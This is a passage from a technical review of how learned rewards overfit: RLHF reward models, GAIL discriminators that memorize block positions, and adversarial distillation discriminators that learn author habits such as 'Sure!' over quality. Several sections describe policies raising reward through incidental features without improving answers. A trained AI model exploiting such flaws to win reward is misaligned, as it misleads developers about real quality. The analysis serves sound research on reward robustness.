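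A quality feature stands out only if it is more accurate than the best accidental one. If its true accuracy is a, this requires roughly

n > ln m / (2(a - 0.5)²)

With 10,000 accidental features, a quality feature needs about 115 pairs if it is right 70% of the time, 460 if it is right 60% of the time, and more than 1,800 if it is right 55% of the time. Its accuracy approaches 50% as the policy catches up with its references, so a pool that is large enough early in training can become too small later.

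The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, but in Ye and colleagues' batches each teacher response appears in eight pairs, so an accidental feature of one response counts eight times. For features of the teacher's writing, the effective sample size is closer to 256 than to 2,048.

### Why training usually fits less than it could

Both calculations describe what a reward model could fit, which may be far more than it learns in a few small updates. At the start of training, when all scores are equal, every pair has the same influence on the weights. In a batch of 256, a feature that correctly predicts the preferred response in 70% of pairs gets a net push of 0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4. A detail that appears in only one pair gets 1/256, about a hundred times less. A single update therefore mainly strengthens the common features.

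On later passes, once the reward model ranks most pairs correctly by a wide margin, those pairs have little influence and the remaining errors dominate the updates. If no general feature explains these errors, the model can fix them only by memorizing details. Stopping early helps prevent this memorization, but it protects less against an accidental feature that is common in the pool. Such a feature gets a push of 0.26 if it is right in 63% of pairs.

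Pretraining also helps, because the network already represents general properties of text and doesn't have to build features from the pool alone. Learning rates are usually small as well. Ye and colleagues used 0.000001, and Wolf and colleagues used 0.00001.

InstructGPT's reward model overfitted in a single pass over its data when the developers shuffled all the comparisons together. Annotators had ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which produced up to 36 comparisons per prompt. In a group of nine, each response appears in eight comparisons, so one pass in effect trained the model on it eight times.

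They solved this by putting all the comparisons from a prompt into the same update and averaging the losses. The reward model no longer overfitted, and its validation accuracy and loss improved considerably. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as typical practice and adds that averaging stops prompts with many responses from dominating the loss. Ye and colleagues' loss also averages over the eight pairs that share a teacher response.

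Developers still often train reward models for only one pass over the data. *HelpSteer3* (2025) did so even though its dataset was small, training one model for 94 updates with 32 distinct examples each. *RLBFF* (2025) also used one pass for its Bradley-Terry models. But both relied on earlier findings, including those of *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024), so they don't add independent evidence of overfitting.

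*Iterative Data Smoothing* traces overfitting to responses that appear in few comparisons. Suppose one response's true score is 1 point higher than another's, so it should win 73% of comparisons. If annotators compare the pair only once, training with the Bradley-Terry loss keeps widening the score gap in favor of whichever response won, which is the wrong one 27% of the time. With many comparisons, the loss would be lowest near the true 1-point gap. In a pool of fresh samples, annotators usually compare each pair only once.

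Direct tests suggest that repeated passes do less harm. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), a second pass improved accuracy in some configurations, while a third brought no strong benefit. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports no significant drop in held-out accuracy after five passes on datasets that mostly had tens of thousands of pairs. Accuracy can miss some overfitting, however, because growing confidence in wrong rankings raises held-out loss without changing accuracy.

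### Adapting the GAN measures

Karras and colleagues' measures of overfitting use the discriminator's scores for individual images. The Bradley-Terry loss fixes only the difference between two scores, so a version for reward models should use the margin, r(better) - r(worse). The measure that compares training images with held-out ones becomes

R_v = (average training margin - average held-out margin) / average training margin

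If the average margin is 4.0 on training pairs and 2.2 on held-out pairs, R_v is (4.0 - 2.2)/4.0 = 0.45. It is 0 when the margins are equal and 1 when the held-out margin is zero. It exceeds 1 if the reward model tends to rank held-out pairs the wrong way round. Multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't change R_v, but R_v is unreliable early in training, when the training margin is close to zero.

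Estimating R_v also requires enough held-out pairs. If individual margins have a standard deviation of 3, the average margin over 100 held-out pairs has a standard error of 0.3. This sampling error alone could easily shift R_v by 0.1 in this example.

The measure based on the signs of training scores becomes

R_t = 2 × (pair accuracy) - 1

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines pair accuracy as the share of pairs the reward model ranks correctly, with ties counting as half. R_t is then the average sign of the margin.

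A high R_t, like a high r_t, doesn't necessarily mean overfitting, because the references may really be better. In Ma and colleagues' main run without older samples, the discriminator preferred the teacher's response to a fresh student response 89.4% of the time on average, which gives an R_t of 0.79. The teacher was GPT-5-Chat and the student had only 7 billion parameters, so real differences in quality could explain much of this preference. A procedure like ADA would still keep strengthening the augmentation, because 0.79 is above its target of 0.6.

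Disagreement among human annotators provides another check. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If they chose independently, even a model that always picked the more popular response would match an individual annotator at most about 84% of the time. Training accuracy well above that would suggest that the reward model is memorizing individual choices.

Held-out measures don't fully predict what happens when a policy optimizes against the reward model. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust. But in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), small differences in validation loss among models with 44 million parameters didn't predict which would be overoptimized. The model with the highest loss wasn't, while others with lower losses were.

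### What to hold out

A GAN needs a held-out set only for its real images. A reward model with a small pool could memorize the policy's responses, the references, or facts about particular prompts. Changing these one at a time shows which it has memorized. The accuracies in this example are invented:

| Prompt | Reference | Policy response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Seen | Seen | 98% |
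| Seen | Seen | New | 95% |
| Seen | New | New | 80% |
| New | New | New | 70% |

Replacing the policy's responses with new ones lowers accuracy by 3 points, so the reward model has memorized few of the old responses. Replacing the references with other answers from the same teacher lowers accuracy by another 15 points, which suggests that the model had memorized many of the original references. The last 10 points of the drop come from what the model learned about particular prompts, such as that the answer to one of them is 1,440. A test that replaced only the policy's responses would have shown 95% accuracy and missed most of the memorization.

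This affects how to read Ma and colleagues' figure of 89.4%. The student responses were new, but the paper doesn't say whether the discriminator had already trained on the prompts and teacher responses.

Memorizing policy responses can directly affect their rewards. Ma and colleagues update the discriminator on some of the student's latest responses, then use it to score all of them. A response in the discriminator's batch could therefore score lower than an equally good one outside it. One small update probably has little effect, but repeated passes over the same batch could have more. Ye and colleagues avoid the problem by updating the policy first.

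Near-duplicates can also make a test misleading. InstructGPT's developers removed prompts with long shared openings and divided the data by user, so that no user's prompts appeared in both the training and validation sets. They also tested reward models on annotators whose choices were not in the training data. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%, so the models had learned little specific to particular annotators.

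Testing a reward model on new prompts is the right way to check for memorization, but it doesn't show how accurate the rewards are during training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that the policy receives rewards only for its own current outputs on its own training prompts, so accuracy on other data can be misleading. Developers therefore also need to compare the reward model's scores for fresh responses to the training prompts with independent judgments of quality.

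### Experiments that vary the amount of data

No published experiment appears to vary only the number of fresh samples per round and measure the reward model on fully held-out pairs. The closest evidence comes from studies of other questions.

Gao and colleagues trained reward models on fixed datasets of different sizes. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance on held-out data. Training for four passes instead of one did not change the gold score, while using four times as much data improved it substantially. The reward models seem to have learned very little from the small datasets, because confident memorization would probably have pushed the held-out loss well above that of random guessing. The threshold isn't universal, since Wolf and colleagues' reward models were useful after training on only 1,000 pairs.

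Aouad and colleagues used datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons, making one pass over each, and found that performance improved smoothly with dataset size. By their formula, about half of the improvement over this range comes from the first 10,000 comparisons. But every prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and gave one training update, while the largest covered 1,000 prompts and gave 500 updates. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of more comparisons, more prompts and more training. All the responses also came from one fixed policy.

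*Visualising Policy-Reward Interplay to Inform Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that retraining after every 5% of the dataset was unstable, while retraining after every 20% worked. For HH-RLHF, which has 161,000 training samples, these shares would be about 8,000 and 32,000 samples. The instability may not be due to overfitting, because retraining less often also gave the policy more time to learn from each version of the reward.

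*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) tested one, three, five and seven fresh responses per prompt over three rounds. The policy's win rate stayed between 43.9% and 46.0%, with no trend, even though the number of training pairs varied tenfold, from 6,733 to 68,819. However, the method trains the policy directly on preferences, without a reward model that could overfit, and even its smallest pool was several times larger than Wolf and colleagues'.

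Much smaller datasets can be enough in simpler domains. In the control tasks of *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), 50 labeled pairs of trajectories worked as well as the full 2,000, and even two pairs gave good results. Each label compares two long sequences of states and actions, and the range of possible behavior is much narrower than in open-ended text.

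## What did discriminators in robot imitation memorize?

The best-documented case of a learned reward memorizing its examples comes from robotics. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) trained simulated robot arms to imitate human operators. It started from Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a discriminator provides the reward. In one task, the discriminator learned to recognize where some blocks were lying instead of what the arm was doing.

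### Memorizing block positions

Human operators steered the arm through 100 demonstrations of each task. The discriminator examined one moment at a time, mainly through small camera images, and estimated the probability D that it came from a demonstration. The policy's reward for that moment was

r = -log(1 - D)

A D of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.69, and a D of 0.01 gives 0.01. To measure real performance, the researchers separately counted the steps at which the task was complete, up to 200 per episode.

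GAIL learned to lift a red block that was alone on the table, but it failed when the researchers added irrelevant blue and green blocks. Behavioral cloning, which trains a policy to predict the operators' actions, did about as well as before, so the extra blocks had not made lifting itself much harder.

The blocks started in different positions in every episode, but the demonstrations contained only 100 starting arrangements. According to Żołna and colleagues, the discriminator memorized all 100 and so classified its training data perfectly. It could classify any other arrangement as coming from the policy.

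They tested this explanation using a stronger version of GAIL that cuts episodes short (actor early stopping, described below). In one test, the policy's training episodes began from arrangements in the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use the positions to tell whether a human or the policy was moving the arm. Performance improved greatly, even though the final evaluation still used new arrangements. In the other test, the researchers recorded 25 extra demonstrations and kept them out of training. The discriminator's output approached 1 for the demonstrations it had trained on but was below 0.5 for the new ones, so it classified them as the policy's. Karras and colleagues had found the same pattern with held-out photographs.

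The policy had no control over the starting arrangement, so once the discriminator recognizes it, every frame from the policy gets almost no reward, whether or not the arm lifts the block. The researchers simulated the extreme case by fixing the reward at 1 for demonstration frames and 0 for the policy's own. On the simple lifting task, the policy still reached about half the score of their best method, probably because its training data included the demonstrations. With the extra blocks, it scored less than 5 out of 200.

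Another experiment tested a source feature, the gripper's color, which differed between the demonstrations and the policy's samples. GAIL's performance fell again, even with early stopping and augmentation. Like the greeting "Sure!", this color is a clue that testing on held-out demonstrations would not have exposed.

### Why success makes the problem worse

Early in training, the discriminator can distinguish the policy from the expert without using block positions or gripper colors, because the policy still waves the robot's arm about and the expert does not. This difference disappears as the policy improves.

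Suppose that the expert always succeeds and that the policy succeeds in a share s of its episodes. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of both and judges only by success, its accuracy is

1 - s/2

If every demonstration succeeds and half the examples are demonstrations, a discriminator that looks only at task success is 100% accurate against a policy that always fails, 75% against one that succeeds half the time and 55% against one that succeeds 90% of the time. An incidental feature that is right 80% of the time is therefore more accurate than task success once the policy succeeds more than 40% of the time.

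Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, make the same argument and attribute the problem to the labels. The discriminator has to treat every episode from the policy as a negative example, even when the policy did exactly what the expert would have done.

Wrong labels can ruin the reward only when an incidental feature is also available, because the discriminator can then reduce its loss by giving the policy's successes the same low score as its failures. If success were the only feature available, the ideal discriminator would give successful episodes a D of 1/(1 + s) and failed ones a D of 0. Even when s is 0.9, a success would earn a reward of 0.75 and a failure would earn nothing.

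*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect in BabyAI, a simple grid world where the policy follows written instructions such as "go to the yellow key". It compared ordinary GAIL with a version that used the environment's true outcomes to remove successful episodes from the negative examples. The policy never received these outcomes as rewards. The table gives success rates in percent for small and large sets of demonstrations. The last column shows a remedy that doesn't require true outcomes.

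| Task | Demonstrations | GAIL | Successes removed | Fake instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 2,000 | 52.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| Go to an object | 125,000 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Pick up an object by location | 5,500 | 60.4 | 98.2 | 96.5 |
| Pick up an object by location | 354,000 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| Put one object next to another | 3,900 | 26.9 | 66.7 | 98.2 |
| Put one object next to another | 250,000 | 94.9 | 97.4 | 99.3 |

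Removing the successes helped far more when demonstrations were scarce, as one would expect if the discriminator was memorizing them. But the filter also gave the discriminator information about which episodes had failed, which GAIL lacks, and some of the improvement may come from that.

The remedy in the last column pairs each of the policy's episodes with a randomly chosen wrong instruction. An episode that correctly reached the yellow key is then a real failure at picking up a box, for example. This can create a new shortcut, because the wrong instruction may mention an object that isn't in the room, which lets the discriminator identify the mismatched pair from the starting scene alone. The paper therefore adds a second discriminator that learns to tell finished demonstrations from unfinished ones.

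Xu and Denil correct the loss instead. Leaving out a small tolerance term, their loss is

loss = η L(demonstrations, success) + max(0, L(policy, failure) - η L(demonstrations, failure))

L(A, b) is the average loss from labeling the episodes in A as b, and η is the assumed share of successes among the policy's episodes. The formula counts all of the policy's episodes as failures, then subtracts the part of the loss due to successes, which is estimated from the demonstrations.

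*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* trained more than 500,000 policies and found that this kind of loss did better than the best general-purpose regularizer on the two tasks with human demonstrations. But the loss assumes that the policy's successes look like the expert's. If the two grippers have different colors, the successes look different, and the subtraction no longer cancels the right examples.

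### Actor early stopping and constraining sets

One of the block-lifting study's two remedies, actor early stopping, ends training episodes before the policy has spent much time in the completed state. The lifted block then appears often in the demonstrations but rarely in the policy's data, so the discriminator can still use it to recognize the expert.

Ending episodes after a fixed number of steps worked well, but only if the researchers tuned the number for each task. Their automatic rule ends an episode when the discriminator's score has been above the episode's median so far for ten steps in a row. With this rule, GAIL matched the human operators at lifting a block, stacking two blocks and putting a block in a box. Ending episodes based on the true task outcome worked even better. Early stopping was not enough for harder tasks, and it failed completely at inserting one block into another.

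The main remedy, task-relevant adversarial imitation learning (TRAIL), adds what Żołna and colleagues call constraining sets. These are two collections of frames, one from the expert and one from the policy, that differ only in incidental features. The first ten frames of each episode work well because the arm has hardly moved, so they show the gripper's color and the blocks' positions but almost nothing about skill.

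The ordinary GAIL objective, which the discriminator tries to maximize, is

G(E, A) = sum of log D(e) + sum of log(1 - D(a))

where e ranges over expert frames E and a over the policy's frames A. TRAIL subtracts the same quantity for frames from the constraining sets, E₀ and A₀, whenever the discriminator can tell these apart at least as well as chance:

TRAIL objective = G(E, A) - 1[accuracy(E₀, A₀) ≥ 1/2] × G(E₀, A₀)

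The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the discriminator correctly classifies 8 of 10 early expert frames and 7 of 10 early policy frames. Its accuracy is 75%, so the second term is active and trains the discriminator to classify these frames less accurately. The term switches off when accuracy falls below 50%. The discriminator therefore unlearns block positions without anyone having to list them as irrelevant.

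TRAIL reached expert-level performance on four varied tasks, including insertion. It also beat the human operators at lifting the red block, both when the two extra blocks were present and when the grippers had different colors. Results were similar with anywhere from 1 to 20 early frames, but slowly worsened with more, presumably because later frames contain real differences in skill. Frames from an arm moving at random worked about as well as early frames.

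### Augmentation was necessary but not sufficient

All these methods also used augmentation. The researchers randomly changed the images' brightness, contrast and saturation, cropped and rotated them, added noise, and sometimes hid one camera's image. They then repeated the lifting experiments without augmentation. The table shows the best score out of 200 in the first 12 hours of training, averaged over several runs.

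| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | GAIL with early stopping | about 165 | about 115 |
| Lift | TRAIL | about 155 | about 165 |
| Lift with extra blocks | GAIL with early stopping | about 30 | about 5 |
| Lift with extra blocks | TRAIL | about 180 | about 10 |

With the extra blocks, augmentation alone raised the score only to 30 and constraining sets alone reached only 10, but using both reached 180. Cropping or recoloring an image makes it harder to memorize pixel by pixel, but the discriminator can still recognize how the blocks are arranged relative to one another. The constraining sets target this arrangement, but they are also small, with only 1,000 early expert frames from 100 demonstrations. Without augmentation, the discriminator may memorize those frames as special cases and keep using block positions everywhere else. The study did not test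 this explanation.

A later experiment with simulated robots showed that the kind of augmentation matters too. *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning* (Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis, 2024) trained policies on expert videos with different lighting from the policy's own. Random brightness changes combined with a contrastive loss scored 895, while an earlier method with the same brightness changes but no contrastive loss scored 65. A broad mixture of brightness, color and geometric changes performed poorly, as did no augmentation. Choosing the right alteration requires knowing in advance which feature to hide, which the paper describes as the method's main limitation.

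### Could generic regularization have worked?

Żołna and colleagues argue that generic regularization, which constrains a discriminator without specifying which features are irrelevant, cannot solve the problem in general. The discriminator must locate blocks in an image to judge whether the arm is lifting the red one. If regularization removed that ability, it would also remove the useful part of the reward.

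In the TRAIL paper's experiments, spectral normalization, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input, helped GAIL slightly, but GAIL still failed on the task with extra blocks. Training only a small network on top of frozen random image features worked better. Combined with early stopping, it beat behavioral cloning on that task but still did clearly worse than TRAIL. These general regularization methods can therefore make memorization harder without preventing it.

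Generic methods look more effective in studies with simpler inputs. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* found that ordinary dropout and weight decay often did as well as regularizers designed for adversarial training. Regularization made little difference on the four easiest tasks and helped more with human demonstrations, possibly because their quirks are easier to overfit, as the paper suggests. But these discriminators received numerical descriptions of the robot's state, which leave out most of the irrelevant detail in a camera image.

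The disagreement is easier to resolve if one separates memorized details from source features. Memorization results from having too few examples, so regularization and more data can both reduce it. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, give a recent theoretical version of this. With N expert demonstrations and K episodes from the policy, they prove that for their regularized method the remaining gap between policy and expert is at most proportional to

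1/K + 1/N

Ten times as much expert and policy data would cut this bound to a tenth. But the gap measures how well the policy imitates the expert, and a gripper's color is part of how the expert's frames look, so more demonstrations would only make the color a more reliable way to identify those frames.

The basic problem persists in newer systems. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) reports that discriminators trained on recorded motion quickly learn to separate expert samples from policy samples perfectly, and then predict 0 for any policy sample.

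### Causal invariance and other uses of extra information

Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, propose a penalty that seems to avoid the need for constraining sets. It favors features that predict the label equally well in data from different settings, such as demonstrations by different experts. For each setting, the discriminator's loss becomes

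loss + λ |gradient of the loss with respect to w, at w = 1|²

where w is a number that multiplies the discriminator's score. If the gradient is zero, the score is already the right size for that setting.

For example, suppose a feature identifies the expert 90% of the time in one setting and 60% in another. Its best score (the log-odds) is 2.2 in the first and 0.4 in the second. No single score is best in both, so the discriminator incurs a penalty for using the feature. A feature that is right 75% of the time in both settings has a best score of 1.1 in both, so using it incurs no penalty.

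On four simulated walking and running tasks, again with numerical states as inputs, the penalty improved average performance over unregularized training in all 16 comparisons and beat a standard gradient penalty in 15. However, the variation between runs was often as large as the gain. A follow-up, *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024), trained new policies on the finished rewards after changing the robots' physics. The penalty, whose strength was tuned separately for each task, again did better than generic smoothness regularization.

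These results don't refute the claim about generic regularization, because the method needs extra information in the form of data from settings that differ in the right way. The follow-up requires demonstrations sorted by source. The penalty also doesn't discourage the discriminator from using color if every expert's gripper is light and the policy's is always dark, because color then predicts the label equally well in every setting. Nor does it penalize complete memorization, because the gradient approaches zero in every setting once the discriminator classifies all its examples with near certainty.

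*Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2021) uses extra data much as TRAIL does. The expert robot and the robot being trained have different bodies and surroundings. The discriminator first compresses each image into a short list of features, and training limits how much these features reveal about which robot the image came from. The limit is nearly zero for images in which neither robot is attempting the task and just under one bit for images of the task, which is enough to tell the two robots apart almost perfectly.

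The limit is deliberately looser because skill itself indicates the source as long as the expert is better than the policy. Features that contained no information about the source would therefore contain none about skill. The table scales performance so that 0 is random behavior and 1 is the expert.

| Task | Both limits | Without task-free images | No limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
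| Running | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Pushing an object | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Striking an object | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

### What is different about text

Żołna and colleagues suspect that incidental features do more harm in robotics than in image GANs because a GAN's generator controls everything the discriminator sees. A language policy falls between these cases, since it writes the whole response but doesn't choose the prompt.

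The prompt corresponds to the starting arrangement of the blocks, but memorizing it does less harm when the reward model trains on pairs. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so anything the reward model has learned about the prompt alone cancels out of the Bradley-Terry loss. Starting the policy from the demonstrators' arrangements had a similar effect in the robot experiment. Anything the reward model has learned about how a particular prompt and response go together, such as a memorized reference answer, does not cancel.

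A feature that reveals a sample's source causes different problems depending on whether the policy can change it. The robot could not change how its gripper looked, so its reward stayed low whatever it did and it learned little. A language policy can stop saying "Sure!", so its rewards may rise and training may appear to go well even if its answers are no more accurate.

Constraining sets are harder to build for text because the first sentence of a response may already contain the answer, whereas a robot's first frames contain almost no evidence of skill. The closest equivalent would be pairs in which the policy's response and the reference are equally good, so that any consistent difference in score must come from incidental features. For mathematics, a program could find pairs in which both final answers are correct, although one explanation might still be clearer. For most writing, someone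 would have to judge the quality of both responses, and the reference rule is attractive mainly because it avoids that work.

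## Do retrained language reward models learn quality, or who wrote the text?

A language reward model trained under the reference rule learns what distinguishes the reference author's text from the policy's. That includes quality wherever the reference author writes better answers, but also greetings, favorite words and formatting. Policies trained on such rewards have usually improved, but there is much less evidence that the reward models can rank a policy's own answers by quality, which is what the training uses them for.

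### How generative adversarial distillation works

Distillation trains a small student model to reproduce the abilities of a larger teacher. When only the teacher's text is available, the usual method is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's responses, called sequence-level knowledge distillation (SeqKD). The student then trains only on the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own. Generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which Ye and colleagues used with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, trains the student on its own responses.

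The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that turns the features of the last token into a score. Both networks first go through a warmup, one pass over the data in which the student imitates the teacher's responses and the discriminator learns to rank those responses above the student's. Then the main loop begins:

1. The student writes eight responses to each prompt.
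2. The discriminator scores all eight.
3. The student trains on these scores with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares responses to the same prompt.
4. The discriminator trains on eight pairs, each made up of the teacher's response and one of the student's.

In step 3, GRPO converts each score r into an advantage:

advantage = (r - average of the eight scores) / standard deviation of the eight scores

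Responses with positive advantages become more likely and the others less likely. The teacher's score does not appear in this formula, so the student learns from comparisons among its own responses, even though the discriminator learns to compare the teacher with the student.

### What the best possible score measures

Ma and colleagues give the ideal score for this kind of training as the log of the ratio of teacher probability to policy probability. This result follows from a short argument. Take one prompt and two possible responses, A and B. The teacher writes them with probabilities t_A and t_B, and the policy with probabilities p_A and p_B.

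Training pairs that contain both responses come in two forms. With frequency t_A p_B, the teacher wrote A and the policy wrote B, so the label favors A. With frequency t_B p_A, it was the other way round and the label favors B. If d is the score of A minus the score of B, these pairs contribute

-t_A p_B log sigmoid(d) - t_B p_A log sigmoid(-d)

to the expected loss. This is lowest when the predicted probability that A wins equals the actual share of these pairs that A wins:

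sigmoid(d) = t_A p_B / (t_A p_B + t_B p_A)

Solving for d gives

d = log(t_A / p_A) - log(t_B / p_B)

If every response gets the score log(t / p), this equation holds for all pairs at once, so no other set of scores can have a lower loss. Any other scores with the same loss differ only by a constant added to every score for that prompt. This assumes that both authors could write every response. If only the teacher could write A and only the policy could write B, the loss would keep falling as the gap between their scores grew.

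An example shows how quality and habit compete in this score. Suppose that the teacher answers correctly 90% of the time and the policy 60% of the time. The policy begins 95% of its answers with "Sure!" and the teacher 5%, and the greeting has nothing to do with correctness. The two traits then make separate contributions to the score:

- Being correct is worth log(0.9/0.6) - log(0.1/0.4) = 1.79.
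- Leaving out "Sure!" is worth log(0.95/0.05) - log(0.05/0.95) = 5.89.

A wrong answer without the greeting "Sure!" outscores a correct answer with it by 4.1, so the policy will drop the greeting first. If retraining keeps the discriminator up to date with the policy, the bonus for dropping the greeting shrinks, and it reaches zero once the policy uses "Sure!" as rarely as the teacher does. Correctness then decides the ranking. This is a good argument for frequent retraining, because habits that are easy to change stop affecting the reward after the policy has changed them.

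The same formula scores correct answers above wrong ones only while the teacher is more accurate than the policy. If the policy reached 95% accuracy while the teacher stayed at 90%, a correct answer would score 0.75 lower than a wrong one, because wrong answers would now be more typical of the teacher than of the policy.

With a small pool, the reward model may not learn the ideal score for correctness at all. If the greeting alone separates most pairs by a wide margin, those pairs have little further influence on training, so training does little to teach the model arithmetic.

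### How recognizable is a model's writing?

Real language models have far more distinctive habits than one greeting. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which of five chat models had written a response. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The models were leading 2024 systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and DeepSeek. For each model, they used 10,000 responses for training and 1,000 for validation, all to the same set of prompts. They then removed different kinds of information from the text and trained new classifiers on what was left.

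| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full responses | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Responses paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Responses translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |
| Formatting only, with the text masked | 73.1% |

Word choice is usually enough to identify the author. A linear classifier that used only the frequencies of words and two-word phrases reached 85.5% accuracy. The most distinctive phrases were often transitions and openings, such as "certainly" and "overall" for ChatGPT and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) likewise found that models given the same instruction use markedly different vocabulary and that identifying the author is fairly easy.

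These habits are features of the source rather than memorized details. In a related test with four smaller open models, classifiers trained on responses to one collection of prompts identified which model wrote a response at least 88% of the time on three other collections. A discriminator that relied on such habits would therefore score very well on a held-out test. Learning them also takes little data. With only 10 training samples, the classifier for the four open models was right 40.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

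GAD's warmup should make the student harder to distinguish from its teacher. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. But imitation may not remove every difference. After a similar warmup, Ma and colleagues' discriminator still scored the teacher's response higher than the student's in most new pairs.

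Some traits that reveal who wrote a text also affect its quality. An automatic comparison described ChatGPT's answers as detailed and Claude's as concise, and a reader may have good reason to prefer either style, depending on the question. A classifier's accuracy doesn't measure how much of the difference matters to readers.

### Telling authors apart and ranking one author's answers

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) tested both abilities with the same reward. Its method, PARED, gives the discriminator only eight numbers about each response: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the shares of five topics, and the length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their products. The reward is log D, where D is the estimated probability that a response came from the expert.

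The expert was GPT-5.1, prompted to answer either adults or children, and the policy was the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. On held-out prompts, the discriminator had an AUC of 0.833 on answers for adults and 0.910 on answers for children. AUC is the probability that a random expert response scores higher than a random policy response, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation.

The researchers then had the policy write 16 responses to each prompt and used the discriminator to choose the best. Another language model compared the chosen response with a random one from the other 15, judging each pair in both orders. A pair counted as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. Over 800 comparisons, the chosen response won 383, lost 275 and tied 142, which is a win rate of 58.2% without ties. For adults alone, the rate was 54.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.8% to 59.3%, so the discriminator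 may have been no better than random choice for them.

Wiliński and colleagues point out that telling an expert from a policy is a different task from ranking the policy's answers. Another possible explanation they give for the modest result is that the 16 candidates were often very similar, so even a perfect judge of quality could gain little by choosing among them. The experiment does not show how much each explanation contributes.

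A further check suggests that authorship accounted for some of the high AUC. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of responses, one with the expert prompt and one with a neutral prompt, the AUC for both audiences together was 0.676, compared with 0.875 when the authors differed. But GPT-OSS-20B's answers may have been worse than GPT-5.1's neutral ones, so real differences in quality could explain part of the drop. The discriminator also received only eight numbers, so it could not recognize an author by phrases such as "certainly", as a reward model that reads the whole text can.

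### Why the loss favors equal scores for the policy's responses

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, found a more specific weakness in GAD's loss. Let T be the teacher's score on one prompt, and let r_1 to r_8 be the scores of the student's eight responses, with average m. The loss on this prompt is the average of

log(1 + e^(r_i - T))

over the eight responses. As a function of r_i, this expression curves upward everywhere, because its second derivative is s(1 - s), where s = sigmoid(r_i - T), and that is always positive. Jensen's inequality says that the average of such a function is at least its value at the average point. Therefore

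loss ≥ log(1 + e^(m - T))

and the two sides are equal only if all eight scores are the same. For any given teacher score and average student score, the loss is lowest when the discriminator does not distinguish among the student's responses at all.

Suppose the teacher's response scores 2 and the student's eight responses average 0. If all eight score 0, the loss is 0.127. If four score 1 and four score -1, the loss rises to 0.181.

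This doesn't contradict the formula for the ideal score, which usually gives the policy's responses different scores, because the proof holds the teacher's score fixed. Over many pairs, the teacher also writes some responses like the student's, and raising the score of that type of response lowers the loss on the pairs where the teacher wrote it. This upward pressure on the score is weaker when the two authors' responses are easy to tell apart, because they then share few types of response.

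To see how often scores bunch together, Cui and colleagues divided the standard deviation of each group of eight scores by the standard deviation of all scores at that step, and counted the groups where this ratio was below 0.15. In a complete 1,500-step GAD run with a 3-billion-parameter student, about 8.5% of groups were below this threshold, and the share hardly changed from the beginning of training to the end.

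When all the responses in a group score nearly the same, a meaningless difference in score can affect the student as much as a large one, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If half the responses score 1.00 and half score 1.02, they receive the same advantages as if they had scored 1 and 3.

Cui and colleagues' remedy, groupwise reward geometry conditioning (GRGC), adds a small penalty to the discriminator's loss. The penalty pulls the eight sorted scores toward eight targets, spaced like the quantiles of a normal distribution around the group's average. A second step enlarges the bigger differences before GRPO computes the advantages. With GRGC, no more than 1.9% of groups were flat at any stage, and all of those contained eight identical responses. The rankings also became more stable. When the researchers added 10% noise, the top response stayed on top in 91.3% of groups,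 compared with 79.5% for GAD.

Score differences can become wider and steadier without becoming more accurate. If eight answers are equally good, they should get equal scores, and a penalty that forces the scores apart may make them depend on an incidental feature. A discriminator that always penalized "Sure!" would also produce very stable rankings. The best evidence that GRGC improves the ranking itself is its students' performance on tests with checkable answers, described below.

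### A reward that favored length

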